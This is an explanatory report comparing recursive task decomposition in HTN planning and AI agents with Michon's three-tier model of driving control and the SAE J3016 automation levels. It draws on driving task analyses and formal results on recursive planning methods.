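# Recursive task decomposition and the three-tier model of driving control

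## The three tiers of driving and the task tree

Recursive task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, and splitting those again until a person or a machine can carry out each step directly. Planning programs have worked this way since the 1970s, and AI agents built on language models do the same with long assignments. The three-tier model of driving control, which comes from traffic psychology, divides the driver's work into strategic decisions (where to go), tactical decisions (which manoeuvre to make) and operational control (steering and braking).

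Recursive task decomposition and the three-tier model of driving both arrange work in a hierarchy, with broad aims at the top and small movements at the bottom. Each tier is a class of work, while splitting a task into subtasks is an event that happens during the work, and it isn't obvious that you can learn anything about one by counting the other. The shared hierarchy still makes it tempting to divide an agent's work into strategic, tactical and operational parts. The SAE levels, the best-known scale of machine autonomy, define driving by these three tiers, and some scales for AI agents are modelled on the SAE levels.

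### Michon's three tiers

The psychologist John Michon, of the University of Groningen, proposed the three tiers in 1985. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, give his names as strategic (planning), tactical (manoeuvring) and operational (control). Michon and most driving researchers call them levels, but this report uses "tier" to distinguish them from SAE's levels of automation.

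A driver has to reach the next town by nine. Before leaving, she picks the motorway over the coast road, which is a strategic decision. On the motorway, she decides to overtake a lorry before the next exit, which is a tactical decision. While passing it, she makes small steering corrections to stay in her lane, which are operational.

Strategic work usually spans minutes or more, tactical work seconds, and operational work fractions of a second. Hollnagel and colleagues give figures for a similar model of their own, but it has four control loops, so the figures apply only roughly to the three tiers. Their tracking loop, which holds speed and lane position, runs in under a second. Regulating, which sets a target speed or a position among other cars, takes from one second to a minute. Monitoring the traffic, the signs and the state of the car lasts from ten minutes to the whole journey. Targeting,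 the choice of destination, takes minutes and happens mostly before the journey starts.

Choosing a destination, the top loop, therefore takes less time than the monitoring beneath it. A driver can spend two minutes at the kitchen table deciding on a three-hour drive, so the time a decision takes is different from the time it governs. Anyone who sorts tasks into tiers by duration has to say which of the two they mean.

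Michon sorted driving tasks into three levels, but he did not think that driving consists of only three tasks. In *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, Michon and Kuiken (1992) describe a European project to build an electronic co-driver with at least one function for each level. The levels are planning and navigation (a navigation system), manoeuvring (a collision avoidance system), and vehicle control (control of speed and heading). They call this division conventional, and they also build on an earlier task analysis that breaks driving into some 1,700 elementary subtasks. The two numbers are compatible because the three levels are categories into which the subtasks can be sorted. Researchers have criticised these categories, partly because a driver steers, overtakes and watches the fuel gauge all at once.

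### What SAE J3016 does with the tiers

The tiers reached engineers and lawmakers through the SAE International standard J3016. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) cites Michon for the three types of driver effort and uses them to define the dynamic driving task, the set of all real-time operational and tactical functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task excludes strategic functions, such as scheduling the trip and selecting destinations and waypoints.

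J3016's definition of the dynamic driving task lists six subtasks and tags each with its tier or tiers. Steering and speed control are operational. Planning manoeuvres and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn, indicators or gestures are tactical. The remaining two, watching the road for objects and events and responding to them, are tagged "operational and tactical". This overlap would be a problem in a scheme that had to put every task in exactly one tier, but J3016 doesn't need a sharp boundary because the dynamic driving task includes both tiers in full.

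SAE International leaves strategic decisions out of its levels of driving automation, so automating them does not change a vehicle's level. Its reason is that the user determines these decisions, even when route navigation software does part of the work. The standard allows for fleets in which software also sets the timing, the route and even the destination. In that case the user is the dispatcher, and the software serves the dispatcher's purposes.

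In SAE International's J3016, a decision is strategic because it concerns the trip, such as its destination or departure time. Setting a goal for someone else to carry out is not enough to make a decision strategic. Suppose a driverless car stops at unannounced roadworks and a remote worker draws it a new path around them. SAE classifies this as remote assistance, which may include giving the vehicle "revised goals and/or tasks", and separates it from strategic instruction.

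Some engineers model the tiers as separate controllers. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues study a motorway pilot with a method that looks for hazards in controllers' commands. The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip, the tactical controller chooses a trajectory, and the operational controller follows that trajectory without checking whether it is safe. Feedback travels back up through the tiers. Unlike J3016, Yang and colleagues want the driving system to make the final strategic decision, so that it can refuse a destination it cannot reach safely. However, they leave strategic hazards out of their analysis because these fall outside the dynamic driving task. In such a design, every trip uses the same three controllers, however long it lasts.

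The 2021 edition of J3016 still appears to be current, and a standards retailer lists it as the latest. SAE International dates it to 30 April 2021 and the first issue to January 2014. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme run by an SAE affiliate, still used SAE Levels 4 and 5 when it announced guidance in August on training remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

### The SAE levels do not count tiers

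SAE International's J3016 standard defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. These levels are related to the three tiers, but a level is not the number of tiers a system can handle. The standard describes driving as nested loops, with the operational loop innermost, the tactical loop around it and the strategic loop outside both. The table lists these loops alongside the other factors that distinguish the levels.

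| SAE level | What the system performs | Who takes over when it fails | Conditions in which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing on a sustained basis | the driver drives throughout | does not apply |
| 1 | part of the operational loop: steering or speed | driver | limited |
| 2 | the operational loop: steering and speed | driver | limited |
| 3 | the operational and tactical loops | a user who stands ready | limited |
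| 4 | the operational and tactical loops | the system | limited |
| 5 | the operational and tactical loops | the system | all roads and conditions a driver could manage |

The second column stops changing at Level 3. From that level up, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged. The levels differ in the range of conditions the system is designed for and in the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of those conditions. A Level 3 traffic-jam system that comes upon a crash scene prompts the person in the car to take over. A Level 4 vehicle with a failing component turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help by itself. Until the fallback, both systems handle the same two tiers, and no level, including Level 5, covers the strategic tier.

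The levels are defined by who performs the driving task and who takes over when that fails, according to the roles the manufacturer designed. A driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, as SAE International puts it, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The standard also treats the levels as nominal categories, so the numbers are labels and shouldn't be used in arithmetic.

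This works because the task that the levels divide up, driving in traffic, involves the same six subtasks on every road. A committee could therefore list them once and then ask who does each one. An assignment such as "replace our payment provider" comes with no such list, so making one is part of the work.

### Task trees and HTN planning

A *task tree* records which tasks were split into which subtasks, from the original request down to the steps that an agent or a person carried out directly. Those steps are the *leaves*. Every other task is a *planning node*, where someone or something had to choose the subtasks. The *depth* of a task is the number of splits between it and the original request, which has depth 0. Its *height* is the number of splits between it and the deepest step below it, so a leaf has height 0. In a lopsided tree, neither number can be worked out from the other.

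The best-studied formal account of such trees is *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning. The planner receives a starting situation, a task, a set of executable actions and a set of *methods*. A method is one way to replace a task with subtasks, usually with a condition for using it and an order for the subtasks. The planner picks a task that it cannot execute, finds a method for it whose condition holds, and replaces the task with the subtasks. It repeats this until only executable actions remain. If no method fits a task, it goes back and tries another method higher up the tree.

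Here is an invented example with two methods, for overtaking a vehicle *v* on a two-lane road:

- *overtake(v)*, if the oncoming lane is free: signal, pull out, pass *v*, pull back in.
- *overtake(v)*, if the oncoming lane is occupied: follow *v* for 200 metres, then *overtake(v)*.

The second is a *recursive method*, because its subtasks lead back to the task that it replaces. If the planner has a forecast of the oncoming traffic and finds the lane occupied *k* times before a gap comes, the tree has *k* + 1 planning nodes, *k* + 4 leaves and a maximum depth of *k* + 1. The depth is 1 if the lane is free at once, and 4 if there are three blocked stretches. The methods are the same in every case, so the depth depends only on the traffic.

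SAE International gives deciding whether and when to overtake as an example of tactical effort. All *k* + 1 planning nodes are decisions of this kind, so they all belong to the tactical tier, however many there are. A step that is not split further need not be operational. Signalling is a leaf in this tree, but J3016 lists it as tactical.

An agent built on a language model usually has no library of methods. It writes subtasks for the case at hand, either before it starts or only after a step goes wrong. The vocabulary still applies because each split adds a planning node to the record in both cases.

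### An example: replacing a payment provider

In another invented case, the owner of a web shop asks an agent to replace the shop's payment provider (R). The agent splits this request into three tasks: collecting the terms of the old contract (A), rewriting the payment code (B) and switching live orders to the new provider (C). Only B and C need further splitting, and B splits through considerably more levels than C.

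| Task | Depth | Height |
|---|---|---|
| R: replace the payment provider | 0 | 5 |
| A: collect the old contract's terms | 1 | 0 |
| B: rewrite the payment code | 1 | 4 |
| B1: write the new client | 2 | 0 |
| B2: update the code that calls it | 2 | 3 |
| B2a: checkout | 3 | 0 |
| B2b: refunds | 3 | 2 |
| B2b1: change the refund function | 4 | 0 |
| B2b2: fix a failing test | 4 | 1 |
| trace the failing call | 5 | 0 |
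| correct the rounding | 5 | 0 |
| C: switch live orders | 1 | 1 |
| C1: trial on 1% of orders | 2 | 0 |
| C2: move all orders | 2 | 0 |

The tree has 14 nodes, of which eight are leaves and six are planning nodes (R, B, B2, B2b, B2b2 and C). Its greatest depth is 5. B and C are both one step below the request, at depth 1, but B has height 4 and C has height 1, so they have quite different amounts of work remaining.

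Part of the tree's shape depends on what happened during the run. The agent could only plan to fix the failing test after it had changed the refund function and seen the test fail because of a rounding error. If the test had passed, refunds would have been a single step and B2b would have been a leaf. The same request would then have produced a tree with 10 nodes (6 leaves and 4 planning nodes) and a maximum depth of 3.

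The three tiers cannot correspond one-to-one with the levels of this tree. The longest path runs from R through B, B2, B2b and B2b2 to a leaf, and it contains five planning nodes. If only leaves count as operational, the strategic and tactical tiers have to share those five, and one of the two must hold at least three. This is not a contradiction, because a tier can contain any number of splits, as in the overtaking example. But a statement such as "the agent handles the tactical tier" could refer to one choice of subtasks or to several at successive levels of the tree.

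The driving model has three tiers by definition, while the number of splits in a task tree depends on the task and on what happens during the run. It remains unclear whether some rule can sort the nodes of any task tree into the three tiers with stable, useful results, and what an autonomy scale misses when it assumes a fixed number of tiers. Under J3016, the question of who performs the dynamic driving task has one answer per feature. In the payment tree, subtasks were chosen at six places, and different parties may have made those choices. The owner might have dictated the split of R, approved the split of C, and never known that B2b2 existed.

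## What task analyses of driving show about its levels

If the three tiers match the splits of any task tree, they should match those of driving, the task Michon designed them for. Psychologists and ergonomists have broken driving into subtasks several times since 1970, often to decide what to teach drivers. Their results give little support to the idea that driving divides in three steps. The number of steps depends a good deal on who does the analysis and why.

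### Hierarchical task analysis and its stop rule

The usual method is *hierarchical task analysis* (HTA), which the psychologist John Annett and his colleagues developed in the 1960s to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies listed a worker's movements, which was little help when the job was mostly watching instruments and deciding what to do. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) starts from goals instead, because people can reach the same goal by different actions on different days.

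An analyst first writes down the overall goal and splits it into subgoals. For each subgoal, she notes what triggers it, what the worker does, and what feedback shows it has worked. The subgoals must cover the whole parent goal without overlapping. She also writes a *plan*, the rule for when to pursue which subgoal. A plan can be a fixed sequence or a choice between branches, and it can also call for time-sharing, where the worker pursues two or more subgoals at once. She then splits the subgoals in the same way, "to any desired level of detail", as Annett puts it.

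Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which cleaning the conveyor belt is a leaf at depth 1. Entering a price by bar code is at depth 4, beneath entering the price, pricing the items and dealing with the customer's purchases. In another of his examples, an analysis of a warship's anti-submarine team, the branch for responding to threats reaches depth 6 with the task of giving a situation report.

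Unlike the task tree of a single run, these trees cover the different ways of doing the job that the analyst thought worth including. The checkout analysis, for example, has separate branches for cash, cards and cheques, although a customer normally uses only one of them.

Without a rule for stopping, an analyst could keep splitting a task indefinitely. Annett and Duncan proposed one in 1967. For each operation, the analyst multiplies the probability *p* that the worker fails by the cost *c* of that failure, and stops splitting once the product is acceptable. If it is too high, she splits the operation further to find the source of the error. Often nobody has data on *p* or *c*, so she has to estimate both.

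Suppose an analyst accepts an expected loss of up to £1 per attempt. The figures here are invented.

| Operation | *p* | *c* | *p* × *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes (learner) | 1 in 500 | £5,000 | £10 | split |
| Change lanes (experienced driver) | 1 in 50,000 | £5,000 | £0.10 | stop |
| Set the dashboard clock (either) | 1 in 5 | £0.50 | £0.10 | stop |

The lane change stays a leaf for the experienced driver, but for the learner the analyst splits it into looking, signalling and steering across. Suppose £9 of the £10 comes from not looking properly, and 50p from each of the other two. Signalling and steering are now acceptable, but looking needs another split, perhaps into checking the mirror and checking over the shoulder. The lane change therefore has height 0 in the experienced driver's analysis and at least 2 in the learner's, even with the same road and car. Drivers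 fail at the clock task far more often than at changing lanes, but it stays a leaf because failure costs almost nothing.

The depth of an analysis depends on its purpose and on the skill of whoever will do the task. Annett says that a training programme for novices may need much more detail than a study of how experienced operators cope with new equipment. He also objects to fixing the number of splits in advance (job, task, subtask), as is common in the military and other large organisations, because analysts then describe some parts of the work in too much detail and others in too little. Using "strategic, tactical, operational" as an instruction to split three times would cause the same problem. In as-needed decomposition, an AI agent splits a task only after failing at it or judging it too hard. This is a comparable stop rule, but it doesn't require an estimate of the consequences of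 failure.

Many analysts decide when to stop breaking down a task without calculating anything. Annett cites a survey of task analyses in which only half specified a stop rule. In *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting*, three researchers describing how nurses in Kenya tube-feed sick infants kept breaking the task down until they agreed that the detail suited their purpose.

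Analysts also differ in training and habit. Adams, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Skill components of task analysis*, had novices and eight practitioners analyse three cooking tasks and three communication tasks. The practitioners' trees were two to three levels deep. This is weak support for three tiers, because the sample was small and the tasks had nothing to do with driving. The levels were also goals nested inside goals, with no suggestion that the upper ones were strategic and the lower ones operational.

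In *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis*, Adams, Rogers and Fisk report that 36 novices analysed one task before brief training and five afterwards. The novices rarely split a subgoal any further at first, but their trees became significantly deeper after training. Analysts who completed a whole row of subgoals before splitting any also tended to produce narrower and deeper trees than those who followed the first subgoal all the way down. If training and working order can change the depth of a tree for a cooking task, the depth of a tree for driving is weak evidence about driving itself.

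### McKnight and Adams: 1,500 behaviours and no clear hierarchy

The figure of some 1,700 subtasks that driving researchers quote goes back to *Driver Education Task Analysis* (McKnight and Adams, 1970). McKnight and Adams worked for the US Department of Transportation, which needed a description of good driving to evaluate high-school driving courses. They considered the standard top-down procedure of the time, which broke a system into functions, then human tasks, then elements of behaviour, but decided that it didn't fit and did not use it.

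Their first reason was that driving has no fixed order between starting the car and parking it. They also found that it lacks the "clear hierarchy" of many other systems. Overtaking and joining a motorway both have parts, but stopping for a pedestrian or dimming the headlights for an oncoming car is a response to something that has just turned up and isn't a step in any larger manoeuvre.

McKnight and Adams reviewed some 600 publications instead of watching drivers, because observers would spend most of their time recording routine driving, might never see the rare emergency, and couldn't see what a driver noticed or thought. They listed about 1,000 features of drivers, cars, roads, traffic and weather that might require a response. They asked what each feature required of a driver, then considered the features in pairs and in threes. For example, a snow-covered hill requires something beyond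 what a hill and snow each require separately. A fourth feature rarely made a difference, and when it did, the situation was too specific to be useful.

McKnight and Adams initially identified a little over 1,500 behaviours. Later steps in the analysis added others, which may explain the higher figure that researchers now quote. They then sorted the behaviours into on-road groups (basic control of the car, general driving, and responses to particular situations) and off-road groups (preparation, maintenance and legal duties). The grouping was meant to help readers find things and was "not in any way intended to reflect the inherent structure of driving behavior".

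They could have sorted the same list by the driver's response, such as controlling speed, or by mental process, such as spotting hazards. Even within their own scheme, some entries fitted in two places. Dimming the headlights belonged to both night driving and meeting an oncoming vehicle, so they listed it under one and added a cross-reference.

McKnight and Adams agreed with Annett that the intended use decides how much detail an analysis needs. A learner has to know that he should look in the rear-view mirror, so "checks traffic behind" is not detailed enough for him. However, they did not stop breaking a behaviour down because it was unimportant. They kept every behaviour and afterwards asked driving teachers, police and other traffic safety specialists to rank batches of 25 by how critical they were. The ranking drew on much the same factors as *p* × *c*, such as how well drivers usually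 perform a behaviour and what happens when they don't. McKnight and Adams could therefore describe a harmless operation in full and then give it a low score, where Annett's rule would have left it undivided.

According to *Hierarchical task analysis of driving* (Walker, Stanton and Young, 2001), this was still the only systematic and exhaustive analysis of driving that researchers, including Michon, cited thirty years later. Walker and his co-authors thought that its educational purpose severely limited its value for research, and that very little was known about the structure of the driving task. They offered an HTA of driving to fill this gap, expecting adaptive cruise control and collision avoidance to reach cars within 15 years. Michon's tiers were 16 years old by then, so researchers had been sorting driving tasks into three classes for some time without an agreed account of how the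 tasks fit together.

### Three tiers side by side in a lorry driver's shift

A later analysis, *A hierarchical task analysis of commercial distribution driving in the UK* (2015), uses the names of the tiers. In it, Bedinger, Walker and colleagues adapted an existing HTA of driving a private car to a modern articulated lorry. They drew on the Highway Code, official guides to driving goods vehicles, and the EU directive on working time. They also observed commercial drivers on long-haul shifts by day and night, with heavy loads, on urban deliveries and on an intercity bus, and consulted experts with more than 130 years of combined experience. The full analysis fills over 70 pages of tables. Its top goal, to complete a shift in compliance with the rules, has nine immediate subgoals.

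| No. | Subgoal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-shift tasks | receive the work assignment; find the vehicle |
| 2 | Pre-drive tasks | check the vehicle's systems |
| 3 | Loading | identify the cargo; operate the hydraulic lift |
| 4 | Basic vehicle control | accelerate; decelerate; steer |
| 5 | Operational driving | follow other vehicles; approach junctions |
| 6 | Tactical driving | drive on rural roads; perform emergency manoeuvres |
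| 7 | Strategic driving | listen for sounds; show an appropriate attitude |
| 8 | Unloading and delivery | complete the paperwork; deal with the customer |
| 9 | Post-drive tasks | park; unhook the trailer |

Operational, tactical and strategic driving are all at depth 1 here, so none of them is part of another. HTA notation numbers subgoals in the order they are described, so the numbers don't rank them either. A driver also has to work on several of these subgoals at once. Bedinger and colleagues found that the plans in their analysis often contained many simultaneous cues, especially for surveillance and attitude, which demand constant attention.

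The analysis also uses the names of the levels differently. For Michon and SAE International, strategic decisions concern the trip, but neither of the analysis's published examples of strategic driving involves choosing a destination or a route. The task closest to a trip decision, receiving the work assignment, comes under pre-shift tasks. Steering and braking, which Michon would call operational, have their own subgoal, and the subgoal labelled "operational" includes approaching junctions, which looks more like manoeuvring. "Strategic" therefore means something different in this analysis than it does in J3016.

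Bedinger and colleagues describe how drivers ought to work and deliberately leave out how real drivers adapt. Their operational and tactical parts also stayed very close to the car analysis they started from, so the two analyses aren't independent evidence. Another analyst might well nest the tiers, but competent analysts can put all three side by side and produce a usable description of the job.

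Much of that job lies outside the three tiers. Loading and unloading proved as long and complex to analyse as the driving, and there is little to learn from deciding whether operating a hydraulic lift is a tactical task.

### Four loops running at once

Hollnagel and colleagues are sceptical of both task analyses and Michon's tiers. They want a model of how control works from moment to moment. Their model has four loops, from tracking (speed and lane position) as the innermost to targeting (the destination) as the outermost, and all four can run at the same time. An outer loop sets goals for the loops inside it, and feedback usually travels the other way. A driver who learns she has to arrive earlier may change her plans and start taking riskier manoeuvres. In the opposite direction, a safety system that suddenly intervenes in steering or braking disturbs tracking, then regulating and, if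 the disturbance is large enough, monitoring.

In 1985 Michon asked for a model that "enables control to switch from one level to the other" at the right moments. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that his scheme allows control on only one level at a time, and they object that real drivers pursue several goals at once.

That is a reasonable reading of Michon's sentence, and it counts against the idea that control switches between tiers. It is a much weaker objection to the three classes, because someone can give up the idea of switching and still call steering operational and route choice strategic.

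They also rule out every model based on traditional task analysis because, they argue, such models cannot represent time. This is too strong a claim for HTA, since Annett's time-sharing plans are meant for goals that a worker must pursue at the same time. But these plans don't specify how long each activity lasts or how trouble in one spreads to the others, and the loops are better suited to representing both.

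Like the tiers, the loops are not depths in a task tree. They are nested in a sense, since one regulating loop can contain several tracking loops. But tracking continues for as long as the car is moving, whereas a task tree splits a task once into subtasks that someone can finish.

### Models with more than three tiers

Researchers in driver education have found that three tiers are too few. In 2002 Mika Hatakka, Esko Keskinen and colleagues published a four-tier hierarchy. Its lower three tiers are handling the vehicle, mastering traffic situations, and the goals and context of the trip. They correspond roughly to Michon's operational, tactical and strategic tiers. The fourth tier, above these, is the driver's goals for life and skills for living. Young drivers who control the car well can still crash because they want to impress their friends, and a course that covers only the lower tiers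 does little to help them. Keskinen and colleagues later added a fifth tier for the driver's social surroundings.

The top tier of this hierarchy shows that the tiers don't come from repeatedly splitting a task into subtasks. Nobody divides "goals for life" into trips and then trips into manoeuvres. A young man's wish to look fearless affects how he overtakes, but overtaking isn't a subtask of that wish.

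Other researchers, interested in perception, have extended the hierarchy below the single manoeuvre. They distinguish anticipation over a few seconds from the finer coordination of senses and muscles. The number of tiers seems to depend on the model's purpose, much as the depth of an HTA depends on the purpose of the analysis. For example, a teacher has reason to add motives, but an engineer designing lane-keeping software has no use for them.

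### A class of task and a depth in a tree

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with Michon's model, because his three levels are classes of task, grouped by the kind of decision they involve and the time scale on which they matter. The class of a task such as "choose a gap in the traffic" depends on what the driver is deciding, while its depth depends on how a particular analysis divides driving into subtasks.

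A task that appears in more than one place in a decomposition can sit at different depths while staying at the same level of control. McKnight and Adams analysed "stopping" once and then listed it as a component of other tasks without describing it again. Stopping could therefore be near the top of one branch and far down another, although the driver would use the brake in the same kind of way each time.

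Such classes are worth keeping, however many times a task can be split. Despite their criticism, Hollnagel and colleagues found large differences between their own loops. Tracking needs no conscious attention and leaves a lot of scope for automation, whereas targeting needs concentrated attention and leaves little. A carmaker deciding what to automate has to distinguish the two, and J3016 relies on a similar distinction when it excludes trip decisions from the dynamic driving task.

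This defence has two drawbacks. As in the payment example, we can know a system's tier without knowing how many nested decisions it can manage. Classes are also useful only if different people sort the same tasks in the same way. McKnight and Adams found that their judges largely agreed on which behaviours were critical, but neither they nor Bedinger and colleagues report testing whether independent analysts would put the same tasks in the same groups. The odd contents of "strategic driving" give some reason to doubt that they would.

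These studies describe the work of driving but little of what happens inside the driver, which is a further difficulty when the driver is software. HTA treats an operation as something that a person or a machine could perform. Checking the mirror may take up several lines in an analysis for learners but be a single glance for an experienced driver. The same HTA would fit both drivers. It would also fit a car whose software reached the same goal with one trained network that turns camera images into steering commands without explicit subtasks, or with a planner that splits the manoeuvre many times over.

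Engineers can also copy an analyst's hierarchy into a machine. Bedinger and colleagues mention a proposal to use task analysis in developing support systems for autonomous vehicles, though they think it may be better to study first how real drivers depart from the norm. A vehicle designed from such an analysis might well have three nested controllers, but because its designers would have chosen that structure, it would not be evidence that driving requires three levels.

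## What planning theory proves about recursive methods

Task analyses of driving can't settle how many tiers a task tree needs, because each analyst chooses when to stop splitting tasks. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the methods for splitting tasks are fixed before the planner starts, so we can prove whether three tiers are enough. The answer depends mainly on whether splitting a task can eventually produce the same task again.

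### The formal definition of an HTN problem

Definitions of an HTN problem differ in small ways. The one that Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, use has these parts:

- a finite set of *facts*. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment.
- a finite set of *actions*. Each has preconditions (pre), facts it adds (add) and facts it deletes (del). An agent can execute an action in state *s* if pre ⊆ *s*, and the new state is (*s* \ del) ∪ add.
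- a finite set of *compound tasks*, which nobody can execute directly.
- a finite set of *methods*. Each pairs a compound task with a task network that may replace it.
- an initial task network, an initial state, and a goal (the facts that must be true at the end).

A *task network* is a triple (*T*, ≺, α). *T* is a set of identifiers, and α gives each identifier the name of a task, so the same task can occur more than once. The relation ≺ records which tasks must come before others and may leave some pairs unordered. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of going to work, which consists of leaving the house, covering the distance and getting set up at the office. One method for leaving the house uses the stairs and another uses the lift. Subtasks inherit the position of the task they replace, so with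 either method, leaving the house comes before covering the distance.

A *solution* is a task network that contains only actions and that the planner can reach from the initial network by applying methods. Its actions must also have at least one order that respects ≺, is executable from the initial state, and ends with the goal facts true.

Unlike the overtaking methods described earlier, methods in this definition have no conditions, but the preconditions of actions can serve the same purpose. For example, a method for overtaking can begin with the action "confirm that the oncoming lane is free", which is executable only when the lane is free.

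### The Towers of Hanoi and a repair job

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of *n* disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leaving out the names of the pegs, two methods solve it:

- *tower(n)*, for *n* > 1: *tower(n − 1)* onto the spare peg, move disk *n*, then *tower(n − 1)* on top of it.
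- *tower(1)*: move disk 1.

If *m(n)* is the number of moves for *n* disks, then *m(1)* = 1 and *m(n)* = 2*m(n − 1)* + 1, so *m(n)* = 2ⁿ − 1. Each split lowers *n* by one until *tower(1)* becomes a single move, so the greatest depth is *n*. The number of disks therefore determines the shape of the whole tree, which can be worked out before the first move. Three disks give depth 3 and 7 moves, and ten disks give depth 10 and 1,023 moves.

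A repair job also uses recursion, but its depth is harder to predict:

- *restore*: repair, test, *follow up*.
- *follow up*, if the test passed: close the ticket.
- *follow up*, if the test failed: *restore*.

After *k* failed tests, closing the ticket is at depth 2*k* + 2, which is 2 if the first repair works and 8 after three failures. Nothing in the request determines *k*. A planner that follows the formal definition can't plan past the test without a forecast of the result, since every action in that definition has one known effect. An agent that applies the methods while it works doesn't need a forecast, because it sees the result before it has to choose the next step.

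University slides called *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018) say recursion offers "Iteration with no predetermined bound". Their example is moving a stack of containers of any height. This is closer to Hanoi than to the repair job, because somebody can count the containers before work begins.

### When three tiers are enough

Suppose we give every task a number so that each method replaces a task with lower-numbered subtasks. Each number is then a tier.

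*Such a numbering exists exactly when no task can lead back to itself.* For example, *restore* leads to *follow up*, which can lead back to *restore*, so each would need a higher number than the other. Longer loops make a numbering impossible for the same reason.

A *chain* is a sequence of tasks in which each task is a possible subtask of the one before. If there are no loops, a chain can't contain the same task twice, and since there are finitely many tasks, every chain ends. We can then number the tasks. Each action gets 0, and each compound task gets a number one higher than the highest among its subtasks, counting all its methods. Because every chain ends, this rule gives every task a number, and every subtask gets a lower number than its parent. *HTN Problem Spaces* (Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2012) uses the same rule to identify tasks without recursion.

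*The minimum number of tiers equals the number of tasks in the longest chain.* The numbers fall at every step of a chain, so a chain of *L* tasks needs *L* different numbers. The rule above never uses more numbers than the longest chain needs. For example, it numbers a task 5 only if that task has a possible subtask numbered 4, which has one numbered 3, and so on down to 0, making a chain of six tasks.

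Three tiers are therefore enough exactly when no chain contains more than three tasks, which limits every tree to a depth of 2. Two disks need all three tiers, because the longest chain is *tower(2)*, *tower(1)*, move. No finite number of tiers is enough for the repair job.

If a set of methods has no loops, a task's number is the greatest height it can have in any tree those methods allow. Its height in a particular tree may be lower because the planner may have chosen a shorter method.

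### Task names and filled-in parameters

The proof works for any list of tasks, so the result depends on what counts as one task. In the Hanoi example, *tower(3)* and *tower(2)* were different tasks, because their parameters had been filled in. If we treat everything named *tower* as one task, that task leads to itself and no strict numbering exists, although the puzzle always ends.

| Task | Tiers needed, by name | Tiers needed, with parameters filled in |
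|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 2 disks | no number is enough | 3 |
| Hanoi, 3 disks | no number is enough | 4 |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | no number is enough | 11 |
| Repair job | no number is enough | no number is enough |

*Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) contains a lemma that appears to contradict this table. If the tasks in the methods contain only variables, and no constants such as "disk 1", then a numbering by name exists exactly when a numbering of the filled-in tasks exists, and both use the same number of groups. The paper proves this for somewhat looser numberings, but the argument also works for the strict one, because filling every variable with the same constant turns a loop among the names into a loop among the filled-in tasks.

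The way they fill in parameters resolves the contradiction. They substitute every constant for every variable, which also creates absurd versions of the Hanoi method, such as one in which *tower(2)* has the subtask *tower(3)*. A planner would reject that version only when it compared disk sizes. The Hanoi figures in the table hold only if someone has already removed such versions or has written the countdown into the methods with constants.

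Methods that use constants can need a very large number of tiers. Alford and colleagues build a binary counter in which each number splits into two copies of the next lower number, and zero splits into two copies of an action. One method covers all numbers ending in 1, another covers those ending in 10, and so on, so a ten-digit counter needs only 11 methods. Its longest chain runs from 1,023 down to 0 and then to the action, which makes 1,025 tasks and therefore 1,025 tiers. Starting from 1,023, the counter produces 2¹⁰²⁴ copies of the action, a number with 309 digits, even though no filled-in task leads back to itself.

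### Letting a method stay within a tier

The strict rule might be too restrictive. Waiting for a gap and then overtaking is tactical in J3016, and so is its subtask, overtaking. A more natural rule lets a subtask have the same number as its parent or a lower one.

Three tiers always fit under this rule because we can put every task in one tier and leave the other two empty. To use all three, we need at least three groups of tasks, counting tasks that can lead to each other as one group because they must share a tier. The repair job has four groups: *restore* and *follow up* together, and each of the three actions separately. The rule allows us to put *restore* and *follow up* in the top tier, repairing and testing in the middle, and closing the ticket at the bottom, but we have no other reason to divide them this way.

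The drawback is that a tier no longer limits depth. After 20 failed tests, the repair tree has a depth of 42, and all 42 of its planning nodes are in the same tier. With three tiers, a path through any tree can drop to a lower tier at most twice, but the tiers don't limit how many times a task is split.

Tiers chosen to suit the methods can differ from tiers fixed in advance by their meaning. For example, a driver following a planned route may find a bridge closed. If a method for "follow the road" includes choosing a new route, a tactical task leads to a strategic one, which leads to more tactical ones. The looser rule would then require both kinds of task to be in the same tier, although Michon and SAE International would keep them apart. Rules for sorting finished trees must deal with the same problem.

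### Two kinds of stratification

*HTN Problem Spaces* gives two tests that fall between the strict rule and the loose one. Both sort tasks into ranked groups called *strata*, but they differ in which subtasks may stay in their parent's stratum.

In a *≤1-stratification*, a subtask may stay in the same stratum as its parent task only if it is the method's sole subtask; otherwise it must be in a lower stratum. Single tasks can therefore replace one another in a cycle, but the cycle cannot add tasks each time it repeats.

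In a *≤r-stratification*, a subtask may also stay at the same level if every other subtask must be finished before it, but the others must drop to a lower level. Planning researchers call problems with such a stratification *tail-recursive*.

The repair job is tail-recursive with only two strata, with *restore* and *follow up* in the upper one and the three actions in the lower one. It fails the ≤1 test because *follow up*, as one of three subtasks of *restore*, would have to be in a lower stratum than *restore*, but it can lead back to *restore*. The Hanoi method fails both tests when tasks are compared by name, because *tower* is both its own first and last subtask.

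The tests correspond to two ways of planning. Some planners split all the compound tasks before they look for an executable order. Alford and colleagues prove that such a planner can reach only finitely many task networks exactly when the initial network passes the ≤1 test. Other planners work forwards in time, applying each action to the state when its turn comes and then removing it from the network. A ≤r-stratification guarantees that this method, called *progression*, involves only finitely many situations.

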